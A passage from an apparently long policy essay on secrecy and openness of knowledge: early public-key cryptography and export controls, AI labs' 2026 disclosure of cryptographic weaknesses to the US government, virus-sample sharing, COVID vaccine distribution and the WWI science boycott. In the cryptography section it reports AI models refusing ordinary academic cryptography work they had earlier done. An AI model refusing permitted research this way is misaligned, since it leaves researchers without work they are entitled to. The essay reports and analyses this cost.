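By keeping its discovery secret, Britain lost the credit and perhaps an industry. The MIT inventors patented RSA in the United States and founded a company that a buyer valued at roughly $200 million in 1996. Britain might not have earned as much, since its law does not allow patents on mathematical methods. It also lost the improvements that outsiders would have made. Diffie and Hellman described digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. GCHQ had missed this use. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him that the Americans had done much more with the idea than the British.

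Ellis still defended the secrecy in an internal history written in 1987, arguing that cryptography is an unusual science because it is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. This argument is more convincing for breaking codes than for making them, because a public-key system becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

### Encryption as an American asset

After the academics published, American officials tried to limit who could learn about cryptography and who could buy it. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners might break arms-export law. Stanford's lawyers said the university could defend Hellman but perhaps not his students, so Hellman presented their papers himself. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, was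 trying to patent, but withdrew the order within months after protests. The same year, the Justice Department advised the White House that requiring a licence to publish cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional. The NSA settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

Control over products lasted longer. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. By the early 1990s they could easily get one only for keys of 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. The browser company Netscape therefore offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days by trying possible keys on his institute's idle computers. The same machines would have needed about seven trillion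 trillion years to find a 128-bit key this way.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need an arms dealer's licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that computer code is speech protected by the Constitution and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then changed the rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding decision.

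Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. Anyone could post source code online after notifying the government. Bernstein's case was one reason for the change, and foreign competition was probably a larger one. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so foreigners who could not buy strong encryption from Americans could buy it elsewhere.

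The NSA may have gained several years of easier eavesdropping from the controls, though the size of that gain is secret. Some of the harm is known. Websites and browsers kept supporting the weak export keys long after anyone needed them, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers into using one. More than a third of the secure websites they tested were vulnerable, including some American government sites.

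### What the two labs announced

In the 1970s intelligence agencies knew things about cryptography that companies did not, but by 2026 AI companies were making discoveries that they had to report to the agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so the only fix is to replace the affected methods. The labs said that there was no immediate threat to the public. They added that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are safe from these weaknesses. Both labs plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

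The labs had reported their findings to the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it published in July, describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack put any working system at risk. In November, researchers discussed another of Anthropic's findings, on post-quantum cryptography, at a closed meeting at MIT, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). Using that finding would take a quantum computer far larger than anybody can build, and Anthropic published it after the meeting.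 The company thus withheld details only when publishing them might have put people in danger. This is sensible, but it means that outside experts get to check the findings that matter least.

### Who knew, and when

The public first heard of the weaknesses on 2 December. The NSA told operators of systems that hold national-security information to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. It called this, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other American agencies stated that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. The two notices are easier to reconcile if one considers their readers, since state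 secrets may need protecting from well-funded foreign agencies for decades, while a shopper's card number needs protecting from criminals for a few years.

Some American companies knew more than the public did. Eight of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice that day. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as writing that "we were briefed on something" but that he could not give all the details.

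Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, said on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he confirmed the discovery was new and valid but said that questions about who had made it were "for NSA". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the *Financial Times* named the two labs the same day.

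Britain's NCSC did not change its timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030. Its notice cited the American advice as a reason to take those dates seriously. Whitehouse told reporters that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, urged companies and public authorities to switch quickly to quantum-safe cryptography, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026) linked the appeal to worries about the pace of AI. The BSI could have issued the appeal without a secret briefing, since the NSA's advice was public. The labs' joint statement mentions no government except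 the American one.

China's leaders already suspected that American AI gave other countries an advantage in finding security flaws. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had written that some countries and organisations could discover vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, and named one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, made clear that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. After the December announcement, Chen could point to flaws that the American government knew about and his own might not.

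Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, appealed to both national and global interests in a statement on 5 December. According to Caputo and colleagues, he said that the labs must act in the interest of "the American people and the world", and then that the administration was dedicated to ensuring American leadership. These aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when one government knows how to read messages that the rest of the world thinks are safe.

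People without a briefing had to guess. Bitcoin owners depend on a type of public-key cryptography to prove that their coins are theirs, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) pointed out that the labs had not said whether their findings affected that type. Bitcoin's price fell sharply that week, and anyone who knew the answer could have made a great deal of money.

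### The NSA and further research

The government soon wanted a say in future discoveries as well. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that the NSA had asked the labs to pause their cryptographic research and leave further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. Accounts differ on how far the NSA went. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) described restrictions that the agency was considering, while *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cited a Reuters report of a shutdown that it had already imposed.

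Castro, Grubbs and Soghoian all opposed restrictions. Castro, who works at a Washington think tank, argued that restrictions would leave Americans more exposed, because researchers find flaws that somebody then fixes. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, accepted that the safety concerns were legitimate but thought the NSA might succeed in ending independent research in the field, which it had tried to do at various times for fifty years. Some of his colleagues had already found AI models refusing ordinary academic work that the same models would have done weeks earlier.

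The labs endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These positions are hard to reconcile because academics test whether a cipher is safe by trying to attack it, and a model that refuses to help attackers will often refuse academics too.

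### The dilemma

If the labs publish a method of attack, criminals and armies can use it before everyone has replaced the affected cryptography. If they tell one government, that government can protect itself first and may also be able to read other countries' messages. The NSA has a conflict of interest, because its job is both to protect American communications and to intercept foreign ones.

To see what the choice depends on, suppose that full publication would alarm everyone into replacing the affected cryptography within two years, while replacement after a vague warning would take four. Suppose also that a rival government would find the weakness by itself after three years.

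- If the labs publish, everybody is exposed to every capable attacker for two years.
- If they tell only Washington and the public gets a vague warning, everybody is exposed to the rival for one year and to the American government for all four.

An American who trusts the government would choose the warning, while a Brazilian who doesn't might prefer publication. But if the rival needed only one year, the warning would leave everyone exposed to the rival for three years, so the American should want publication too.

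The case for secrecy is therefore weaker the sooner somebody else is likely to make the discovery. Two labs made it separately, which suggests that a third might soon follow, and the labs wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". But their models and methods may be similar enough that one lab's success is weak evidence of how soon a Chinese lab would succeed. The interval between the two discoveries would help in estimating this, but the labs have withheld the dates. The dates would also show how long the American government had known before it warned anybody else.

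Replacing the cryptography would not protect messages already intercepted and stored. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and it also collects foreign communications on a large scale itself. The labs have not said whether the new weaknesses make decryption easier. If they do, even brief exclusive knowledge of them could be valuable to an agency with a large archive.

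### Possible disclosure rules

Full publication has worked when an attack was still impractical. In 2005 a Chinese team led by Xiaoyun Wang published a weakness in SHA-1, an American standard for checking that nobody has altered a file. Nobody demonstrated the attack in practice until 2017, so the world had 12 years to replace SHA-1. American companies benefited from the Chinese discovery as much as anyone. Full publication is much riskier if attackers could use the result within months.

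The labs could compromise by committing to a publication date. Google's security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Replacing cryptography in banks and power stations would take far longer, so the labs would need a later deadline. Without one, the people holding the secret can always find a reason to wait.

Another rule is to tell whoever can fix the problem, regardless of nationality. When Intel learned in 2017 of serious flaws in its processors, it told large customers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, before it told the American government. American officials complained that the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws first. The rule protected many users quickly. But a secret shared by many companies is hard to keep, and small companies and poor countries rarely get an early warning.

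Telling one government first has a precedent in cryptography. Around 1974 IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers. It strengthened its own cipher against the technique, which it kept secret at the NSA's request. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, explained 20 years later that the United States would have lost its lead over other countries if IBM had published the technique. The change protected users of IBM's cipher, including foreigners, without their knowledge. Ciphers designed elsewhere lacked this protection, and some, including a Japanese cipher called FEAL, failed when Israeli researchers rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990.

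The government that gets the secret must also be able to keep it. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before somebody stole the agency's tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many users had not installed it by May, when North Korean hackers used the flaw in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal the flaws it knows about, weighing intelligence against public safety. Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy. He proposes that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and that NIST rather than the NSA speak for the government. This would help people judge how urgent the problem is without revealing the method. Foreign governments might still distrust cryptographers chosen by Washington, so including some from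 abroad would make the briefings more convincing.

The labs could also have named the affected algorithms but withheld the method. Organisations would then know which systems to replace first. But attackers would also know where to look, which matters more when they can search with thousands of AI agents.

American law may discourage labs from telling other governments directly about attacks on encryption. Export rules still cover technology for defeating encryption, but generally exempt information that is already public. A lab might therefore need a licence to explain an attack privately to the German government, but not to publish it.

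China requires companies to tell the government first. Since September 2021 they have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and they may not share unpublished flaws with most foreign organisations. When engineers at Alibaba found a severe flaw in widely used software that November, they told the American foundation that maintained it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the government. American officials have criticised the rule, saying it gives Beijing's hackers early access to flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI were acting voluntarily, but that may be little comfort to foreigners whose messages are at risk. If a Chinese lab finds the next weakness and tells only Beijing, it will be Americans who have to wait to learn which of their systems are safe.

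## Virus samples and vaccines

Rich countries have usually held the technology in disputes of this kind, but with influenza, poorer countries had virus samples that rich ones needed. A vaccine against a new flu strain starts from a sample of the virus, and in the 2000s many of the most worrying samples came from patients in South-East Asia. Indonesia made a national claim to its viruses and a global claim to the vaccines made from them. The United States took roughly the opposite position, insisting that every country share its viruses while American companies kept their patents.

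### Indonesia's refusal

For decades, national laboratories had sent flu viruses to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network tracked how the viruses were changing and gave suitable strains to vaccine makers. It had no contracts with either the laboratories or the vaccine makers. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

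*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traced the decision to news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. WHO also admitted that others had applied for patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that provided them. Indonesia complained that developing countries gave away virus samples and then could not afford the vaccines made from them.

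Indonesia based its legal argument on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets governments control access to genetic resources in their territory and set terms for their use. Critics called this position "viral sovereignty". It gives viruses roughly the opposite status to seabed minerals, which are the common heritage of mankind. Fidler thought Indonesia's general claim to sovereignty was plausible, since no treaty in force at the time obliged it to share samples. But he thought the biodiversity convention was a poor fit for viruses like H5N1. Governments had written it to stop companies from profiting from plants and animals that local people had protected and learned to use, whereas Indonesia had done nothing to cultivate H5N1 and wanted to be rid of it.

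That reply weakens a claim based on labour but does not defeat it. Indonesian doctors and laboratories found the cases and isolated the virus, which would justify paying them for the work but hardly giving them ownership of the virus. The convention's wording also helps Indonesia more than its purpose does, because it defines genetic material to include anything "microbial".

The American delegation to WHO's annual assembly argued in May 2007 that the revised International Health Regulations, due to take effect that June, required countries to share viruses promptly and without preconditions. The regulations mention only "public health information", and lawyers disagreed about whether virus samples count as information. Indonesia had accepted the regulations, so even before they took effect it had a duty not to defeat their purpose. Russia later invoked the same duty against American seabed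 permits.

The moral reply was that sharing protects everyone, including Indonesians. Scientists need recent samples to see whether a virus is starting to spread between people, whether drugs still work against it and whether tests still detect it. Fidler suggested that countries be obliged to share samples for this surveillance but free to bargain over their use in vaccine production. But the same sample serves both purposes, so Indonesia would have had little left to bargain with once it had sent one for surveillance.

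Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 viruses lasted for most of 2007. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called it "distressing and potentially dangerous", but noted that other developing countries supported Indonesia. The United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six countries build vaccine factories and a stockpile, but the refusal continued. In May 2007 the WHO assembly agreed to negotiate new rules for sharing both viruses and benefits, and Indonesia resumed some sharing that September. Experts had been warning for years that poor countries would get little vaccine in a pandemic, but only Indonesia's refusal got governments to negotiate about the problem.

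A country may not be able to withhold a virus for long, and the more dangerous the virus is to the world, the sooner other countries are likely to have their own samples. In 2016 Brazil's laws on genetic resources held up foreign access to samples of Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, the talks over access became pointless once Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it themselves.

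### The 2011 influenza framework

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, while governments were still negotiating, rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, as Indonesia had feared. WHO eventually got 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed. Negotiators finished the new rules in April 2011, and Shashikant, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, called the deal a milestone.

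WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not ordinary seasonal flu or other diseases. It works through two standard contracts:

1. A national laboratory sends samples from every human case, as far as feasible, to one of WHO's specialist laboratories. The first contract, which laboratories accept by joining the network, governs these transfers. Neither side should seek patents on the samples, and the recipient must try to involve scientists from the country of origin in its research.
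2. A company or university outside the network that wants the virus signs the second contract, with WHO. Disputes under it go to binding arbitration.
3. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs picks at least two commitments from a list of six. It can donate at least 10% of its vaccine output during a pandemic, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. It can make similar promises about antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, with or without royalties. The 10% is negotiable between 5% and 20%.
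4. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs between them each year. The network cost about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies' share would have been about $28 million.

The framework is not a treaty, and most of its provisions are only about what governments "should" do. Only the contracts are binding. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 contracts with vaccine and antiviral makers, who together promise about four times as much pandemic vaccine as was available in 2009. Another 76 are with universities and research institutions, 29 of which offered something in return although they did not have to.

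A company can satisfy its contract without donating any vaccine, for example by reserving doses for sale and granting a licence that earns royalties. Whether the contracts resolve Indonesia's complaint about price therefore depends on what WHO considers affordable. *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient* (Rourke, 2019) criticises the contracts on the grounds stated in its title. The definition of shared material also left out genetic sequences, the written-out code of a virus, because negotiators could not agree on them. A company that can build its vaccine from the sequence has less need to sign a contract.

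No flu pandemic has begun since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. They might be unable to, because the contracts bind a manufacturer but not the government of the country where its factory is.

### Who got the first COVID-19 vaccines

The framework did not cover COVID-19, which is not a flu, so governments improvised. So and Woo (2020) reported in the *BMJ* that buyers had reserved about 7.5 billion vaccine doses by mid-November 2020, before any regulator in Europe or North America had approved a vaccine. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved 51% of those doses. Canada, with a population of 38 million, soon had orders and options for more than 400 million doses.

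These purchases were partly insurance, because nobody knew which vaccines would work. They also paid for factories before companies knew whether they would have a vaccine to sell, which brought the first doses forward for everyone. But buyers whose vaccines all worked kept their place in the queue long after they had enough doses.

COVAX, a purchasing pool run by WHO and two vaccine organisations, was the global alternative. Every country could join, donors would pay for 92 poorer countries, and each participant would get enough doses for 20% of its people before any got more. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered fewer than 1 billion by then, and nearly 2 billion by about the time it closed at the end of 2023. Countries had given about 9 billion doses by the end of 2021, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one.

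Poorer buyers also sometimes paid more. In January 2021 South Africa agreed to pay $5.25 a dose for the AstraZeneca vaccine, while the European Union was paying a little over $2. A South African official said he had been told that rich countries paid less because they had invested in the research. This argument bases the maker's claim on investment, and public money did pay for much of the development. It might justify a discount for the European Union, but it does not explain why South Africa should get no credit for hosting trials of the vaccine.

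In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), the epidemiologist Oliver Watson and colleagues used deaths in 185 countries to fit a model of how the disease spreads, then ran the model again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. Vaccines would have prevented about 157,000 more if every country had reached COVAX's 20% vaccination target by the end of 2021, or about 599,000 more if every country had reached WHO's 40% target.

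These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The model used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Many poor countries do not count deaths reliably, so for them the researchers relied on estimates from another model.
- They left out China, because its size and its very strict lockdowns would have dominated the result.
- They assumed that without vaccines people would have mixed as much as they actually did. Governments would probably have kept more restrictions, which would make 19.8 million too high.
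- In the scenarios where countries met the targets, the extra doses did not come from anyone else.

The last assumption means that the 599,000 deaths resulted from a shortage of vaccines, and not strictly from their unfair distribution. In *Nature Medicine*, Sam Moore and colleagues (2022) used a model to estimate that sharing vaccines according to need from the start would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths in 2021, although infections in rich countries would have risen unless those countries had lifted restrictions more slowly.

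Fairness and saving the most lives are also different aims. COVID-19 mainly killed old people, and poor countries have young populations, so giving every country the same number of doses per person would have sent many doses to people at low risk. But rich countries were vaccinating healthy teenagers while nurses and old people elsewhere waited, and sending those doses to the people waiting would have served both aims.

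### The proposed patent waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend its rules on intellectual property for anything needed against COVID-19. Their proposal covered patents, industrial designs, copyright and trade secrets, and applied to tests and treatments as well as vaccines. More than 100 countries came to support it, but the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted. In May 2021 the United States backed a waiver, but only for vaccines.

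WTO rules already let a government authorise a local company to use a patent without its owner's consent, which is called compulsory licensing. Supporters of the waiver said this was too slow, because it works one country and one product at a time, and a vaccine may depend on dozens of patents. They could point to Biolyse, a small Canadian company that wanted to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for Bolivia. Bolivia signed a deal for 15 million doses in May 2021, but Canada never took the required first step of adding COVID-19 vaccines to the list of products that its companies could copy for export.

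Opponents replied that patents do not contain all the knowledge needed to manufacture a vaccine. Biolyse had experience with cancer drugs but not vaccines, and would have had to work out much of the process without Johnson & Johnson's help. Opponents also warned that inexperienced producers would use up scarce ingredients, and that companies would invest less before the next pandemic if they expected to lose their rights. The investment argument is weaker for COVID-19 vaccines than for most drugs, because governments had paid for much of the research and ordered the vaccines in advance. It still applies to the years of earlier work on the technology, some of which private investors had funded when no pandemic was imminent.

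WTO members reached a decision in June 2022, 20 months after the proposal. It granted much less than India and South Africa had asked for:

| | 2020 proposal | 2022 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Vaccines, tests, treatments and equipment | Vaccines only |
| Rights affected | Patents, designs, copyright and trade secrets | Patents, with a clarification about trial data |
| Who could use it | All members | Developing countries, though it encouraged those already able to make vaccines to opt out |
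| Payment to the owner | None required | Required, but could take the emergency into account |
| Duration | Until most of the world was immune | Five years |

The decision's main change was to let a country use a compulsory licence to produce mostly for export, when such licences normally have to serve mainly the domestic market. Much of the rest confirmed or simplified what governments could already do. Members were supposed to decide within six months whether to extend it to tests and treatments, but gave up in early 2024 without agreeing. By then no country had told the WTO that it was using the decision. That does not prove that patents never mattered, because by June 2022 the world had more COVID-19 vaccine than it could use.

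### Patents, factories or export bans?

In October 2020 Moderna, an American company, promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its know-how. No other manufacturer sold a copy of its vaccine in 2021. Afrigen, a South African company working with WHO, copied the vaccine without Moderna's know-how, but had made only small laboratory batches by February 2022. This suggests that patents were not the main obstacle, and that the waiver would have done little in 2021 without a way to transfer know-how. The evidence is imperfect, because other companies also held relevant patents and few investors would build a factory on a promise that ended with the pandemic.

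Where COVID-19 vaccines went in 2021 depended more on the location of the factories than on total manufacturing capacity, because governments could take the output of factories on their own soil. Africa imported about 99% of its vaccines. A lack of capacity explains the shortage early in the year, but the 9 billion doses given that year were more than enough for a first dose for every adult on Earth.

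Of the possible causes of COVAX's worst shortages, export restrictions best fit the timing. COVAX had relied on the Serum Institute of India, which had both a licence and the know-how to make AstraZeneca's vaccine, so neither patents nor a lack of skill prevented it from producing doses. In March 2021, as infections surged, India began holding back exports, and COVAX warned that up to 90 million doses due in March and April would be late. Large exports did not resume until late that year. India had been one of the two countries asking for the waiver, and when its own people were dying it put them first, as almost any government would have done. The United States exported few doses before the summer. It needed no formal ban, because its contracts gave it priority for doses made in America. The European Union exported many doses but required permission, and in March 2021 Italy blocked 250,000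 doses bound for Australia.

A local factory did not guarantee local supply either. In 2021 a South African plant owned by Aspen was filling vials for Johnson & Johnson, which sent millions of them to Europe while most South Africans were unvaccinated. South Africa's contract with the company barred the government from restricting exports. Earlier and better-funded buyers had secured the doses by contract, a fourth explanation besides patents, capacity and export bans.

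In 2021, advance purchases and export restrictions had the most influence on who went without vaccines. Both mattered because manufacturing capacity was limited, and a lack of know-how slowed its growth. By January 2022, however, COVAX had 436 million doses to allocate and low-income countries asked for only 100 million, because many lacked freezers, staff or people who still wanted the vaccine. Aspen obtained a licence to sell the vaccine under its own name across Africa and received no orders. The earlier shortage partly caused this lack of demand, because doses that arrive a year late are worth much less.

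### What the 2025 Pandemic Agreement would require

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. No country voted against it, but 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran. According to Third World Network (2025), some abstained because of its content and others because they had not finished their domestic procedures or because an annex was still missing. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported that the United States, which President Trump had ordered to leave WHO, stayed out of the final negotiations.

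The agreement extends the influenza framework's bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences through a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system. In return, under the text adopted by WHO (2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a contract giving WHO access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as they are produced during a pandemic. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need. Manufacturers would also make annual payments, and the contracts would include options such as licences for producers in developing countries.

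A 20% share of the 9 billion doses given in 2021 would have been 1.8 billion, about twice what COVAX delivered that year. By 8 April 2021, the world had given about 700 million doses, so a 20% share would have been about 140 million, nearly four times the 38 million COVAX had delivered. These figures assume that every manufacturer had signed, including those in China and Russia, and that no government had blocked exports. The countries eligible for donor-funded COVAX doses had about half the world's people, so a 20% share would have reduced the inequality without coming close to ending it.

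The agreement is weaker on the other causes of the shortage. Governments only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures, such as export restrictions, targeted, proportionate and temporary. They promise to promote the transfer of technology and know-how "as mutually agreed", so a company may refuse, as seabed miners may under the 1994 agreement. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that technology transfer was the last point in dispute in 2025, with some countries insisting that it be purely voluntary and others wanting stronger obligations. Governments that pay for research must have policies that promote fair access to the results. This requirement could matter more than the general promises, because a government can set conditions before it funds the research.

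### The unfinished annex

No country can sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt an annex with the detailed rules for PABS, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The members were due to adopt the annex in May 2026, but on 1 May their negotiators announced that they needed more time, according to WHO (2026). The assembly gave them until May 2027, or an earlier special session, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian diplomat who co-chairs the talks, spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, and News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported that further rounds would follow in January, February and March.

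The main dispute is whether a company must accept obligations before it sees the data. African countries have proposed a "federated" model, in which samples and sequences stay with the countries or regions they came from. To get access, a manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement with the holder and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union prefers a "hybrid" model. *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), a proposal from July, would let countries choose among three ways of giving access under common rules, without requiring anyone to share openly.

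The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the demand for standard contracts as "transactional". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has promised (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia had made much the same point in 2007 by withholding a virus, but this time it asked for a contract. The agreement puts access and benefits "on an equal footing", and Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* that the annex therefore cannot oblige countries to share while letting companies decide whether to take part.

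The best argument for open access comes from January 2020, when a team led by the Shanghai scientist Zhang Yongzhen released the sequence of the new coronavirus online. Moderna had designed its vaccine within two days, without needing a sample. Delays in a pandemic lead to more deaths. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented an average of about 54,000 deaths a day in their first year. Very roughly, then, delaying the whole programme by 11 days would have led to as many deaths as missing WHO's 40% target.

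Contracts need not cause delay, however, if companies sign them before a pandemic starts, as flu vaccine makers have done. Open access also depends on people being willing to publish. The Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the day after the release. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and other countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Pakistan argued at the November talks that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they "can see what comes back".

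A country that insists on a contract could still end up like Brazil with Zika, because once any country publishes a sequence openly, a manufacturer can use it and owe the others nothing. The federated model would therefore need nearly every country, including the United States, to keep its data behind the same contracts, and the United States has left the talks. A levy on vaccine sales would avoid this problem because it would apply whichever sequence a company used, but only governments of countries where the companies operate could collect it.

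Negotiators have also not settled which germs the system covers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the draft still included a note about possibly excluding influenza, which already has its own framework. If influenza were excluded, a company making H5N1 vaccines could keep choosing from the 2011 list, which does not require it to donate any vaccine.

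## What happened to research when knowledge was closed or opened

Defenders of openness expect secrecy to slow research, and defenders of patents expect inventors to invent less if others can copy them. Economists have tested both predictions with natural experiments, in which a government or company suddenly closed or opened a body of knowledge for reasons unrelated to the research that followed. They compare changes in an affected group of scientists, firms or inventions with changes in a similar, less affected group over the same years. This rules out causes that affected both groups equally, such as a recession.

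The method measures differences between groups, not the total amount of research. If scientists leave a closed field for an open one, the gap between the two fields widens, even though science as a whole may have lost little. The studies count papers, citations, patents and sometimes products, so they miss any attack that secrecy prevented, and they seldom show which countries' people benefited.

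### The boycott of German science

In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. Towards the end of the war, scientists from the Allied countries organised a boycott of colleagues from Germany and its wartime partners, which lasted until 1926. German mathematicians were not invited to their field's international congresses in 1920 and 1924. Germans had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, so the boycott cut Allied scientists off from some of the people they had most to learn from.

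*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured what this separation did to research. It used the arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library to see how long foreign research took to reach American readers. A German chemistry journal that took about 26 days to arrive before the war took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27 during the war.

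After 1914, the share of references that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to references to research from home. Citations of the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists mostly did not know about the newer work, rather than reading it and refusing to cite it out of hostility.

To measure the effect on output, the researchers followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared fields that had relied on enemy research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists had depended heavily on Germany, while American biologists mostly cited other Americans. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year in leading journals than they would have if their output had changed as the biologists' did. The estimates imply that Italian physicists, who had relied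 on enemy research more than almost anyone, published about 55% fewer papers than scientists who had relied only on leading research from home.

Losing access to the best work did the most damage. Relying on the enemy's top 1% of papers, ranked by later citations, had at least twice the estimated effect of relying on its top 3%. The most productive scientists also lost the most papers. A ban that leaves most of a country's research available could therefore do a lot of harm if it covers the few papers everyone else builds on.

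The study's main weakness is that it cannot fully separate the effects of the boycott from those of the war, because its main estimate compares all the years after 1914 with all the years before. The result holds when the researchers leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they allow for each country's war deaths. But scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have published less, though the drop was about half as large. In the main estimate, a gap that large between the two groups would appear by chance about one time in seven, although the gap is clearer under some other definitions of leading research. The study is therefore good evidence that scientists suffer when foreign research becomes hard to get, but weaker evidence about the boycott in particular. The affected scientists' relative output had not recovered by 1930, even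 though by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. Either the separation did lasting damage or something else was also holding these fields back.

### Taking German patents

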